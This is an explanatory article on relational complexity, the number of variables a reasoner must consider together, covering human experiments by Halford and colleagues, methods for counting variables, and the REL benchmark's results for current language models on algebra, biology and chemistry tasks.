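# Measuring how many interacting variables language models can reason about at once

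## What is being counted, and where people reach their limit

Relational complexity measures how hard a single step of reasoning is by counting the variables that someone has to consider together to take that step. A variable is anything in the problem that can take different values independently of the rest. The Australian psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues developed the measure to explain why people get stuck on some short problems but easily solve much longer ones. They estimate that human adults can consider at most about four variables at once. Since 2023, researchers have applied these methods to large language models and tried to find the number of variables at which the models start to fail.

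### Choosing a restaurant

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, explain the count with the example of a person choosing where to eat. In the simplest case, only money matters, and a list of pairs matching each amount of money to a restaurant describes the whole situation. If the occasion is important, the person will want a more expensive place, but importance may have a large effect when they have plenty of money and hardly any when they have little. Because the effect of importance depends on money, the list now needs triples of money, importance and restaurant. Hunger can add a fourth variable, since it makes people extravagant, though only if they are not really poor, and the list then needs quadruples.

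Such a list is a relation, and the number of roles in it is its arity. "Bigger than" has two roles, one for the larger thing and one for the smaller. "x plus y equals z" has three. The restaurant choice has four, one for each variable: money, importance, hunger, and the restaurant itself, which the other three determine. Psychologists call these binary, ternary and quaternary relations.

A relation is useful only to someone who knows which value fills which role. Linking a value to its role is called binding, and it can go wrong even when every item is present. Suppose John loves Mary and Tom loves Wendy. Someone who remembers only that John and Tom love someone, and that Mary and Wendy are loved, cannot say whom John loves. A relation can also be used without variables, as in understanding "John loves Mary", which only requires filling the roles once. But seeing that covering the same distance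 in half the time doubles the velocity involves three variables, because it requires thinking of distance, time and velocity as quantities that can change, with no particular values in mind.

The count is taken at the hardest single step of a task, however many steps the task has. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each one is easy. Halford and colleagues use a sentence that has only nine words but makes most readers stop and start again: "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." It means that the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. The sentence is hard because English provides almost no cues for assigning the three nouns to the three verbs one at a time, so the reader has to work out who saw whom, who met whom, and who slept all at once.

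People can reduce the number of variables they have to consider at once by splitting a task into smaller steps (segmentation) or treating several elements as one unit (chunking). A test of the limit therefore has to prevent both.

The count predicts some things that a task's appearance does not. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* (Phillips, Wilson and Halford, 2009) discusses two abilities that seem unrelated: inferring that John is taller than Sue because John is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than Sue, and understanding that a grocery store has more fruit than apples. Relational complexity theory treats both as ternary, and children master both at around the age of five. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two entities, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four. This agreement is less clear-cut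 than it seems because the analyst has to decide what the units are. Phillips and colleagues point out that the height problem becomes ternary by joining two binary relations between people, and the fruit problem by joining three binary relations between classes. It is hard to see how anyone could have got from the first analysis to the second.

### From seven items to four

Working memory keeps information available while a person is using it. Most of the familiar tests of it measure storage, for example by having participants repeat a string of digits read aloud. Relational complexity concerns processing, a word Halford and colleagues reserve for information that constrains the current decision. To add 79 and 86, a person might add 9 and 6 to get 15, set the 5 aside and carry the 1. The 5 is now in storage, and the next step does not depend on it. The person is processing the 7, the 8 and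 the carried 1, which together determine that step. Halford and colleagues also cite experiments in which holding material for later did not necessarily interfere with people's reasoning at the time, which would be odd if both drew on a single store.

The best-known number in this field, seven, is an estimate of how much people can store in memory. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven chunks, which are units of any size, such as a digit, a letter or a whole word. Later work lowered the figure. Donald Broadbent found in 1975 that people recall items from long-term knowledge in groups of about three, and suggested that Miller's seven was the combined output of two systems that each hold three or four. A 1984 study of visual scanning found that people typically took in four items at once, with a range of three to five. Nelson Cowan also put the limit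 at about four chunks. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* illustrates Miller's estimate with seven unrelated digits, such as 9 1 7 0 3 1 2, and Cowan's with four meaningful groups, such as 911 007 101 123. When the British Psychological Society reported on a meeting about Cowan's work in November 2024, in *The value of a simple theory of working memory*, the figure was still three to five.

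Not everyone accepts Cowan's limit of four units. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compare his model with a seven-unit rival and regard how best to assess the limit as a matter of debate. The limit also depends on what people are storing, so no single figure applies to all material. The studies that *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reviews put the span at around eight for digits, close to six for concrete words, between four and five for colours, and only one or two for shaded cubes.

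Even in plain memory tests, the limit may be on binding each item to its place. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) tested people on a randomly selected word from lists of different lengths. People made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly confused the right word with another word from the same list and very rarely chose a word that had not been there. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one belonged.

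Halford and colleagues get from a limit of four chunks to a limit of four variables by arguing that the two are the same kind of unit. "John played cricket at the oval on Sunday" has slots for a player, a game, a place and a day, and the content of each slot can be called either a chunk or the value of a variable. If people can deal with four chunks at once, they should be able to deal with a relation that has four roles. This is probably the weakest step in the 1998 paper, which separates processing from storage but bases its estimate for processing largely on studies of recall and scanning. The direct evidence was thin, since it came from a survey of what people believed they could do. The survey asked 30 academics and graduate students, all experienced with statistics, to name the most complex statistical interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said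 three-way and six said four-way.

### Thirty academics and a set of bar graphs

Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain then tested the limit itself in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They also used statistical interactions, but this time people had to solve problems.

An interaction is a case where the effect of one factor depends on another. Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, later built a version of the task around cakes, which makes it easy to follow. People prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones. If that preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes, there is a two-way interaction, and its size is a difference between two differences:

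(fresh carrot − frozen carrot) − (fresh chocolate − frozen chocolate)

where each term is the height of one bar in a graph of how much people like each cake. If this quantity is itself larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, the interaction is three-way. If that change differs again between rich and low-fat cakes, it is four-way. Every new factor with two values adds one more layer of differences and doubles the number of bars, from four to eight to sixteen. Halford, in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), described the four-way case as "relations between relations between relations between pairs of bars".

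This task is useful because it is hard to simplify by either of the usual methods, splitting the problem into parts or combining variables into chunks. Someone who knows everything about the plain cakes still can't tell whether there is a four-way interaction, so splitting the problem up does little good. The 2005 experiment also used fictitious variables, so participants had no ready-made chunks for them.

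The participants were 30 academics used to interpreting this type of data. Each problem gave them bar graphs of an interaction and an incomplete verbal description of it, which they had to complete to match the graphs. The interactions ranged from two-way to five-way. The experimenters timed the answers and asked participants after each problem how confident they were. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and confidence fell too. Participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) reports that their remarks afterwards included "I kept losing information" and "I just lost track".

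People may have struggled with the four-way problems because of the amount of reading, since a four-way problem has twice as many bars as a three-way problem and a longer description. Du and Sun controlled for this by comparing one four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems, which balanced the number of bars and the amount of information in words. The text and graphs also stayed on the screen until the student answered, so students didn't have to memorise them. (The study mainly tested whether a warm-up exercise with analogies would help, and it made no difference to accuracy.) Of 86 students, 63 got both of the paired three-way problems right, and 50 got both of the four-way problems right. The average time rose from about 52 seconds to about 65. So some of the difficulty comes from having to put the variables together. But the students still solved about 72% of the four-way problems,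 where guessing among the four options would give 25%. This looks more like a gradual decline than a sudden failure, and the 1998 paper had predicted a "soft limit". Du and Sun did not test five-way interactions, so their control does not cover the point where the academics fell to chance.

How people behave beyond the limit matters as much as where it lies. They sometimes keep working but leave out part of the problem. Halford and colleagues compare an overloaded person to a researcher who runs an experiment with three factors and then analyses them only two at a time. Most of the conclusions would be correct, but they would miss the three-way interaction. In the University of Queensland release, Halford gave the more practical example of a worker under pressure, who may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision.

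### Whether the outcome counts as a variable

Both papers arrive at the number four, but the 1998 paper counts the outcome as a variable and the 2005 paper counts only the factors. Under the 1998 paper's rule, an interaction between three factors is a relation among four variables, because the thing they affect is the fourth, just as the restaurant was the fourth variable in the choice of restaurant. The 2005 paper's abstract moves from results on four-way interactions to a limit of "a structure defined on four variables", and Halford called the four-way interaction a four-dimensional task. The outcome is easy to leave out in the cake problems because the description starts from a preference for fresh over frozen, which combines the outcome and the first factor into one entity. But liking for the cake still varies, so the 1998 paper's rule would count it.

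| Interaction | Bars, with two values per factor | Variables, outcome counted (1998) | Variables, outcome left out (2005) | Result in the 2005 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way | 8 | 4 | 3 | Better and faster than four-way |
| Four-way | 16 | 5 | 4 | Significant fall in accuracy and speed |
| Five-way | 32 | 6 | 5 | Chance |

On the 1998 count, performance falls between four and five variables, as the theory predicted. On the 2005 count, the same data show that people already struggle with four variables and cannot manage five. A claim that a person or machine "can handle four variables" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the outcome is counted, which changes the number by one, and whether "can handle" means doing well or merely beating chance.

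### How a language model gets to an answer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, typically dozens. In the standard design, each layer starts with a step called attention. For each token, this step computes how much weight to give that token and every token before it, then mixes in information from them according to those weights. The numbers for the word "it" can therefore reflect a noun from three paragraphs earlier. The layer then transforms each token's list separately. The next layer repeats both steps on the results, so later layers work with information that earlier ones have already combined.

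A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. It produces a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and starts another pass. An answer of 200 tokens therefore takes 200 passes. The number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions, so each pass has a fixed number of successive steps.

A model can get more steps by writing intermediate text before its answer, which researchers call written reasoning or chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes input for all the passes that follow. A model adding 79 and 86 can write that 9 and 6 make 15, and later passes can use the 15 without working it out again. This is segmentation with written partial results, which are unavailable to a model that has to answer immediately.

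None of this suggests that a model should have trouble with four or five variables. The academics complained of losing information, but a model has no comparable way of losing it. As long as the text fits within the length the model accepts, every token stays available to attention at every layer. If the human limit came from forgetting, there would be little reason to look for a similar one in a language model. But the students in Du and Sun's experiment had everything in front of them and twice did worse relating four factors than relating three. Evidently, people can see all the variables and still struggle to use them together. It is not obvious why the same should be true of a system with access to its entire input at every step, or at what number of variables the trouble would begin.

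## Working out how many variables a task demands

To find the number of variables at which a model starts to fail, a tester needs tasks that demand a known number of variables. The tester has to get that number by analysing the task. If it came from the results, the tester could call every failed task complex, and the claim that complex tasks are hard would be true by definition. Halford and colleagues' rule is to count the variables at the task's hardest step, assuming the least demanding strategy available to humans.

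### The hardest step, done the easiest way

Putting eight objects in order of size involves only three variables, though two critics of the theory counted eight. Halford, Wilson and Phillips explained why in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective* (1998), their reply to published commentaries. Someone who knows that A is larger than both B and C can't tell whether the order is ABC or ACB until they learn whether B is larger than C. That decision involves three objects, and the person can build the rest of the series through more decisions of the same kind.

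The number of variables a task demands depends as much on the strategy as on the step. In one experiment with young children, the premises were that a red block goes above a green one and the green one above a blue one. Some children built the tower, which they could do one pair at a time. Others had to say in advance whether red or blue would be higher, so they had to combine both pairs mentally. Building was easier, but once the experimenters accounted for how many relations the children had to consider in a single decision, the difference between building and predicting was not significant.

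Building the tower pair by pair is segmentation, which only works for someone who knows how to divide up the task. Deciding whether 4/8 equals 12/24 involves four numbers. A person can do it by working out that each fraction is 0.5 and comparing the results. Each division involves only three numbers, the two in the fraction and the answer. But someone who had never learned this method would have to invent it, which requires understanding how all four numbers are related. People who cannot represent the whole structure usually need someone to teach them the steps.

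Chunking instead reduces the load by combining several variables into one. Velocity relates three variables, but a speedometer shows it as a single number. That is enough for a driver who only wants to stay under the speed limit, but working out how a change in distance or time would affect the velocity takes all three variables again. A person can relate a chunk to other things, but must unpack it to reason about the relations inside it. Chunks can also contain other chunks. Acceleration is a change in velocity over time, and force is mass times acceleration, so a physicist can reason about force while considering no more than four variables at once.

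People form chunks when they repeatedly encounter the same elements together. Testers can therefore discourage chunking by using new combinations, even in a familiar setting. For example, people know what "taller than" means, but they won't have memorised the heights of three strangers called John, Tom and Peter.

If people can neither split the task nor chunk it, they may solve a simpler version instead that still gives mostly correct answers. Someone who can relate only three variables may therefore do well on a task that supposedly requires four, unless the simpler version gives wrong answers to the questions asked.

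### Splitting a table and putting it back together

The number of roles in a relation can overstate how complex it is. Halford and colleagues define its effective complexity as the lowest arity to which people can reduce it without losing information, and they test for this by splitting the relation into smaller ones and rejoining them. Their example starts with three facts:

1. John played tennis at the school.
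2. John played soccer at the park.
3. Mark played soccer at the park.

John played tennis at school and soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. This looks like a ternary relation between a person, a game and a place. To test it, we can split the facts into two lists of pairs that both include the game. One list shows who played what (John–tennis, John–soccer and Mark–soccer), and the other shows where each game took place (tennis–school and soccer–park). Rejoining the lists by game gives the original three facts with nothing added or missing. The effective complexity is therefore binary, because the game determines the place regardless of who is playing.

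Now add a fourth fact: Mark played soccer at the school. The list of who played what stays the same, but the list of places gains the pair soccer–school. Rejoining the lists gives five rows:

| Person | Game | Place | One of the four facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | tennis | school | Yes |
| John | soccer | park | Yes |
| John | soccer | school | No |
| Mark | soccer | park | Yes |
| Mark | soccer | school | Yes |

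The pairs no longer contain enough information to rule out John playing soccer at the school. Splitting the relation by person or by place also produces false rows. Even keeping all three lists of pairs would not help, because John played soccer, John played at the school, and someone played soccer at the school. Only the full triples show that John never played soccer at the school. The relation is now truly ternary, although the new fact introduced no new person, game or place.

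An obvious way to try to avoid a three-way relation is to name each event, such as JTS for John playing tennis at the school, and then list only pairs: JTS–John, JTS–tennis, JTS–school. Every relation would then be binary. Halford and colleagues answer that whoever creates the name has to process the person, game and place together first, and that people are unlikely to have suitable names ready for a new task. This is a good answer for a person who has just seen the facts for the first time, but weaker for anyone who has had a chance to learn the names.

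The test applies to a set of facts, not a single fact. In their reply to critics, Halford and colleagues said that the complexity of "John played cricket at the oval on Sunday" is indeterminate, even though the sentence has four roles. They also compared two sets of equations to solve for x. The first set is x + 4 = 7, x + 3 = 7, x + 4 = 8 and x + 3 = 8, and the second is x + 1 = 7, x + 1 = 8, x + 1 = 5 and x + 1 = 6. All eight equations have the same number of symbols, but three things vary in the first set and only two in the second, where the number added to x is always 1. A tester who writes many versions of an item but accidentally keeps one element the same therefore makes the task simpler than intended.

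### Why "taller than" becomes ternary

"Taller than" relates two people, so it may seem that drawing a conclusion from two such statements should also be binary. Halford and colleagues use the reduction test to argue that it is ternary. Suppose that Anna, Ben, Carl and Dora are in order of height, with Anna the tallest. Four inferences combine two premises into a conclusion:

| First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
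|---|---|---|
| Anna > Ben | Ben > Carl | Anna > Carl |
| Anna > Ben | Ben > Dora | Anna > Dora |
| Anna > Carl | Carl > Dora | Anna > Dora |
| Ben > Carl | Carl > Dora | Ben > Dora |

Suppose this table is split at the second premise, so that one list pairs the two premises and the other pairs the second premise with the conclusion. "Carl > Dora" then appears with two first premises and two conclusions, and the lists don't show which first premise goes with which conclusion. Rejoining the lists produces two extra inferences. One is that Ben is taller than Dora because Anna is taller than Carl and Carl is taller than Dora. Ben is in fact taller than Dora, but that doesn't follow from these premises, which don't mention him.

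The argument has a gap that the example with John and Mark does not. A third list, pairing first premises with conclusions, would rule out both invalid inferences, because "Anna > Carl" never appears there with "Ben > Dora". A person could therefore check an inference by comparing two statements at a time, checking whether the premises share a middle name, whether the conclusion starts with the same name as the first premise, and whether it ends with the same name as the second. Transitive inference is ternary for people who combine the premises into a single order, as they seem to do when they hear the premises once and have to work in their heads, but it need not be ternary for a solver that is good at matching names.

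### A Latin square at three levels

The Latin square task is like a small Sudoku. Each of four symbols may appear only once in every row and column of a four-by-four grid, and the participant must work out which symbol belongs in a marked cell. *Planning Following Stroke* (Andrews, Halford and colleagues, 2014) describes three levels of difficulty, based on an analysis by Birney and colleagues. The grids below illustrate these levels with the letters A to D. Each grid has five letters filled in, a question mark in the cell to solve and dashes in the other empty cells.

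| | Binary | Ternary | Quaternary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A B ? D | A B ? – | – A – – |
| Row 2 | – A – – | – – – A | B – – A |
| Row 3 | – – – A | – – D – | A – – B |
| Row 4 | – – – – | D – – – | – – ? – |

In the binary grid, the top row already has A, B and D, so the answer is C. Nothing outside that row matters.

In the ternary grid, the top row has only A and B, which leaves C or D. The column containing the question mark has a D, which on its own leaves A, B or C. Only C fits both, so the participant has to combine a row with a column.

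The quaternary grid has nothing else in the question mark's row or column, so that approach fails. But the bottom row must have an A, and the first, second and fourth columns already have one, in rows 3, 1 and 2. The A must therefore go in the third column, where the question mark is. To see this, the participant has to relate the bottom row to three columns.

A row with three letters and a gap has four elements, so the label "binary" makes sense only if the solver treats some of them as a unit. The ordering from binary to quaternary is convincing, but the claim that the hardest grid involves exactly four variables depends on what the analyst counts as one unit.

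Items can also require several steps. In one ternary problem that Andrews and colleagues describe, the participant first combines a row and a column to fill in a cell other than the marked one, and can then solve the marked cell from its row alone. The second step is binary, but the problem is ternary because the first step is.

Du and Sun varied complexity and the number of steps separately in a Latin square experiment with 215 students. Average accuracy was 96% on binary items, 90% on ternary items and 60% on quaternary items. Going from one step to two made no significant difference to accuracy, though it raised the average time from about 5.9 seconds to 8.4. This is good evidence that complexity is distinct from the number of steps. The size of the drop from ternary to quaternary items is harder to interpret. Each grid disappeared after 12 seconds, and students spent an average of almost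 10 seconds on the quaternary items, so some may have run out of time.

The number of steps in a task can seem to explain its difficulty better than relational complexity does when the two rise together. Andrews and colleagues gave 83 people, 43 of whom had had a stroke, the Tower of London, a puzzle in which players move four coloured disks between three poles to match a picture. Average scores fell from 96% on binary problems to 79% on ternary and 38% on quaternary ones, as the theory predicts. But the more complex problems also tended to need more moves, and the number of moves was more closely correlated with accuracy (−0.90) than relational complexity was (−0.71). With only 15 problems, the study had little chance of separating the two effects.

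Robinson, Cocchi and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem in *Relational Integration Demands Are Tracked by Temporally Delayed Neural Representations* by using only Latin squares that people can solve in a single step, so participants never had to remember an intermediate answer while working on the next one.

### Do different tasks measure the same thing?

If relational complexity reflects a general limit, people who can handle complex Latin squares should also do well on other complex tasks. The best evidence for this comes from *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, which reports on nearly 800 twins and siblings, most of them in their late teens. They did three tasks: Latin squares, putting letters in order from a set of premises, and working out who did what in complicated sentences. A single component, a weighted combination of the three scores, explained 63.9% of their variation.

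That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the best single component would explain a third of the variation even if the three tasks were completely unrelated. The correlations between the tasks were 0.40, 0.47 and 0.56, which imply a component of roughly the reported strength. Each task also correlated with IQ about as strongly, between 0.47 and 0.56. The three tasks clearly have something in common, but much of it could be general intelligence.

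The combined score was fairly stable. When 20 pairs of twins repeated the tasks about three months later, the correlation between their old and new scores was 0.78. For Latin squares alone, the correlation was 0.44, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.64. Excluding three people who had improved a lot raised it to 0.60. A single short Latin square test is therefore a rather unreliable way to rank individuals, even though the averages for the three levels differ clearly.

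Andrews, Birney and Halford (2006) tested how well people understood harder sentences such as "the man that the dog chased fell" and easier ones such as "the dog that chased the man fell". Scores on Latin squares or on combining premises predicted understanding of the harder sentences even after the researchers controlled for understanding of the easier ones, but scores on ordinary working memory tests did not. However, *The Measurement of Task Complexity and Cognitive Ability*, a thesis on adult reasoning, found that correlations were generally inconsistent across relational complexity tasks.

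Items at the same level of complexity may also differ greatly in difficulty from one task to another. Du and Sun's students scored 30 percentage points lower on quaternary Latin squares than on ternary ones. When another group put letters in order with no time limit, their average score fell only from 9.66 out of 10 on ternary problems to 9.52 on quaternary ones, although the quaternary problems took them over 60% longer. Complexity is therefore more useful for comparing items within a task, where other things can stay equal.

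### The objection from strategy

The rule refers to the least demanding strategy, but people use different strategies. One critic, Pascual-Leone, argued that chunking and segmentation were "theoretical loopholes". If people do well on a supposedly complex task, a defender of the theory can always say they must have chunked it.

Another critic, Sweller, pointed to pairs of problems that have the same structure but differ greatly in difficulty. One example is the question "If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow?" With the days numbered from Sunday as 1 and tomorrow as x, the question becomes x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6. This simplifies to x + 2 = 6, so x is 4 and tomorrow is Wednesday. Most people find the equation easy and the question about days very hard. Sweller took both to have the same relational complexity, which would mean that relational complexity could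 not explain the difference in difficulty.

Halford and colleagues replied that the two problems do not have the same complexity, because people solve them differently. Each step of the arithmetic involves at most three numbers, and people have already learned which steps to take. For the question about days, they have to devise the steps themselves, which requires relating most of the question's parts at once. Complexity depends on the process people use, so researchers need independent evidence of that process before they can make a testable prediction.

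This answers Sweller but seems to widen Pascual-Leone's loophole. Halford and colleagues replied to Pascual-Leone that people cannot choose their strategy freely, because information that interacts has to be considered together. For example, "John is smarter than Stan" leaves open whether John is first or second out of three, and "Tom is smarter than John" leaves open whether he is second or third, so both premises are needed to place him second. Halford and colleagues also said that they had predicted the effects of complexity on several tasks, including one about balancing a scale, before anyone observed them. Successful predictions like these are the best protection against explaining away failures later, so the theory's strength depends on its record of making them.

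The most troubling case for a tester is a correct answer that involves no relations at all. Researchers can train an animal to choose A over B, B over C, and so on, then offer it B and D, a pair it has never seen. Even pigeons tend to choose B. Simple models of learning explain this by how strongly the animal came to prefer each item during training, so it need not have reasoned that B beats C and C beats D. Halford and colleagues accept this explanation and conclude that this version of the task does not require transitive reasoning. They could reach that conclusion because researchers had spent decades working out how people and animals perform such tasks.

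The least demanding strategy is harder to identify for a language model than for humans, who have broadly similar abilities and can describe some of what they do. Nobody has a comparable list of the strategies available to a model. It might miss an easy method that any adult would use, and fail an item for reasons unrelated to the number of variables. It might also have a method that no person would think of. The three letter grids above are flawed in this way because a solver could get them all right by choosing the one letter missing from the grid or, if more than one is missing, the most common letter. A person is unlikely to notice this rule in three puzzles, but a model that has learned from a great many similar puzzles might well pick it up.

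Chunking is just as hard to rule out. A laboratory participant has not seen three strangers' heights before, but a tester usually cannot know which combinations appeared in a model's training data, or which the model learned to treat as a unit. Names for whole events, such as JTS, are less implausible for a model trained on a large share of the internet's text than for a person facing a new task.

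Requiring an immediate answer doesn't prevent segmentation either, because a single forward pass goes through many layers in sequence. A model could fill in one cell of a Latin square in an early layer and use it in a later one without writing anything down.

The reduction test avoids part of this difficulty because it concerns the facts rather than the solver. A system that keeps only pairs cannot tell that John never played soccer at the school, so a model that answers correctly without guessing or using some other clue must use information about John, soccer and the school together. But the test cannot show whether the model combined them in one step or several, or already had a single unit for them. A complexity of four therefore describes the item as people solve it, and is only a hypothesis about what a model has to do.

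## Raising the number of variables while holding the rest fixed

To find out whether the number of variables limits a model, a tester can build a series of questions that differ only in that number and see where accuracy falls. This is hard because adding a variable usually also adds something to read, a step to calculate or an element to list in the answer. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (Fesser, Ektefaie, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents REL, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) designed to separate these factors. Computer programs generate its questions in algebra, biology and chemistry, so testers can produce new ones at each level of difficulty. The paper reports that accuracy falls "consistently and monotonically" as relational complexity increases. Accuracy does fall steeply on several tasks, but the number of variables is rarely the only thing that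 changes.

### How many elements, and how hard each one is to identify

REL defines relational complexity much as Halford does. It distinguishes this from operand complexity, which is the difficulty of identifying or working out each element, regardless of how many there are. Adding two numbers involves the same relation whether they have one digit or twenty, but twenty-digit numbers are harder to handle.

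The paper illustrates its ratings with Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people see a grid of shapes with one missing and choose the shape that completes the pattern. If the solver only has to find a matching shape, the rating is 1. If the two other shapes in the row are enough to determine the missing one, the rating is 2. If the missing shape has to fit both its row and its column, the rating is 4 because the answer depends on four known shapes.

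REL replaces the shapes with numbers. Rules A1 to A4 apply to a flat grid with n rows and n columns. Rules A5 to A7 apply to a stack of grids, which the authors call a tensor, where a number can also depend on numbers in another layer. The model has to discover the rule for itself and choose among eight answers, so guessing gives 12.5%. These are the average scores on the project page, *Exploring relational reasoning capabilities in LLMs with REL*:

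| Rule | What determines the missing number | REL's rating | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | All numbers in a row are the same | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A2 | Each number is the previous one plus or minus a fixed amount | 2 | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| A3 | Every row has the same n numbers in a different order | n | 80% | 59% | 54% |
| A4 | The last number in a row is the sum of the others, with some columns subtracted | n | 28% | 24% | 17% |
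| A5 | Sum of four numbers in fixed relative positions | 4 | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| A6 | Sum of five numbers in fixed relative positions | 5 | 59% | 51% | 54% |
| A7 | Sum of the neighbouring numbers, modulo 7 | 6 | 11% | 12% | 11% |

The authors' example of A1 has the rows 633, 633, 633 and 354, 354, 354, followed by 761, 761 and a gap. A solver only has to copy 761. Their example of A5 is much harder:

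| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 6, 5 | 13, 24, 29 | 76, 84, 114 |
| Row 2 | 4, 8, 9 | 17, 25, 31 | 78, 88, 115 |
| Row 3 | 1, 7, 9 | 17, 22, ? | 77, 88, 112 |

Each number in layer 2 is the sum of the column containing the same position in layer 1, plus the layer 1 number to the left of that position. For the 31, the column is 5 + 9 + 9 and the number to the left is 8. For positions in the first column, "left" wraps round to the third, so the 13 is 3 + 4 + 1 + 5. The missing number is therefore 5 + 9 + 9 + 7 = 30. Layer 3 follows from layer 2 in the same way.

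The rating of 4 covers only the final addition, which is easy. Most of the difficulty is in finding which four numbers to add. The missing number has 29 and 31 above it, and the available answers are 7, 16, 24, 30, 32, 45, 52 and 63, so someone could avoid much of that search by narrowing the answers down to 30 and 32 without ever finding the rule.

The effect of grid size depended on the rule. On A1 and A2, the models still reached about 91% on the largest grids (30×30). On A3, Claude and Gemini fell to chance at that size, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by nearly 40%. On A4, only GPT-5.2 did better than chance on 9×9 grids, at 21%, and all three models failed on larger ones. But larger inputs improved accuracy on A5, from 56–64% to 77–87%, and on A6, from 41–50% to 53–64%. That makes sense if the difficulty is finding the rule, because a larger stack contains more examples of it while the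 number of terms to add stays the same. Accuracy on A7 stayed at chance at every size.

### Shared DNA and missing molecules

The main biology task, B1, is about homoplasy, where distantly related organisms share a feature they didn't inherit from a recent common ancestor. The program creates a random evolutionary tree, typically with 50 taxa (groups of organisms, such as species), and simulates a DNA sequence for each taxon. It then picks some taxa that are not close relatives and overwrites the same stretch of their sequences with identical letters. The model receives the tree and all the sequences, and has to say whether there is homoplasy and, if so, list exactly the taxa involved. REL's rating is the number of taxa involved. Average accuracy fell from 35% with 4 such taxa to 1% with 25.

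The chemistry tasks use molecules written as strings of text:

- **C1** asks whether all the molecules in a list have the same formula. In one example, each of five molecules has three carbon, three hydrogen and three chlorine atoms, connected in different ways, so the answer is yes. The average score was 65.7%.
- **C2** asks for the largest connected structure that all the molecules share. The average score was 38.1%.
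- **C3** lists some of the molecules that have a given formula and asks for all the others. There are 29 to find on average, and the models found 26.0% of them.

The authors rate the complexity of both C1 and C2 at 2. They attribute the lower score on C2 to operand complexity, since finding a shared structure is harder than counting atoms. C3 has no single rating because its complexity grows with the number of possible molecules and the number already listed.

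Another biology task, B2, is the closest to the experiment in which academics interpreted statistical interactions. The model is given data on how well a protein works with every combination of a few mutations, and has to choose the best description of how the mutations affect each other. With two mutations, the relevant quantity is again a difference between differences. In the paper's example, the original protein scores 2.40, the two single mutants 1.75 and 1.25, and the double mutant 0.57. If the two losses added up, the double mutant would score 0.60, and 0.57 is close enough to that for the mutations to count as independent under the task's threshold. On the three largest datasets, GPT-5.2 scored 81–83% with two mutations, 28–35% with three, 40–47% with four, 13–16% with five and 7–12% with six.

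The rise from three mutations to four is the opposite of what relational complexity predicts. The scores for five and six are below the 25% expected from random guessing. Losing track of the variables and guessing would not explain scores that low, so something must have led GPT-5.2 towards particular wrong answers.

### What the authors' controls establish

REL makes a good case that the size of the input alone is not the problem. A 30×30 grid has 900 cells whether it follows A2 or A3, yet the models did well on A2 and badly on A3. Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, showed the same pattern. From the smallest grids to the largest, its accuracy fell from 91% to 82% on A2 but from 65% to 14% on A3. On C1, average accuracy rose from 56% with 5 molecules to 71% with 50.

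However, A2 and A3 also differ in how much information is relevant. A solver can complete an A2 grid from a few nearby cells but needs a whole row for A3. The models may therefore struggle with the amount of relevant information, whether or not they have to consider it all at once.

A regression for B1 estimated how much each feature of the questions contributed to the results. The number of taxa was the strongest feature for every model. Of the variance that the features could explain, it alone accounted for 24% for Claude, 32% for Gemini and 44% for GPT-5.2, while the next strongest feature accounted for 7%, 17% and 6% respectively. The regression cannot separate relational complexity from the length of the answer, because in B1 they are the same number.

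Operand complexity also mattered. In 9×9 A3 grids, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 91% with 5-digit numbers to 87% with 10-digit numbers and 36% with 20-digit numbers. In B1, the models averaged 25% when the shared stretch made up 25–30% of the sequence, and about 1% when it made up less than 5%. This difference is nearly as large as the effect of going from 4 taxa to 25.

The authors also tried to help the models in several ways:

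| Help | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the token limit from 4,096 to 16,384 | A4 and A5 | Gains of about 2 to 3 percentage points |
| The same | C1 to C3 | Average change of 0.4% |
| One worked example | C1, C2 and C3 | Gains of 6.6, 3.4 and 6.0 points |
| Instructions to work in four steps | B1 | 45% to 65% with 4 taxa, 15% to 25% with 10, 5% to 10% with 20, no change at 5% with 25 |
| Best of five attempts | B1 | 47% to 60% with 4 taxa, no change with 10 or 20, 0% to 7% with 25 |

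None of this removed the decline, but the tests were small. Each rule and size had 125 puzzles, and the higher token limit helped GPT-5.2 solve just four more A5 puzzles. The best-of-five test had 15 questions per level, so the gain with 25 taxa was a single question.

A higher token limit also does not ensure that a model will think for longer. *RELIC* (Petty, 2025), a separate benchmark, tests whether models can tell if a string of symbols follows a set of grammar rules. As the problems became harder, even advanced reasoning models used fewer reasoning tokens and moved from working through the rules to guessing. If the same happened in REL, raising the limit would have made little difference, whatever caused the errors.

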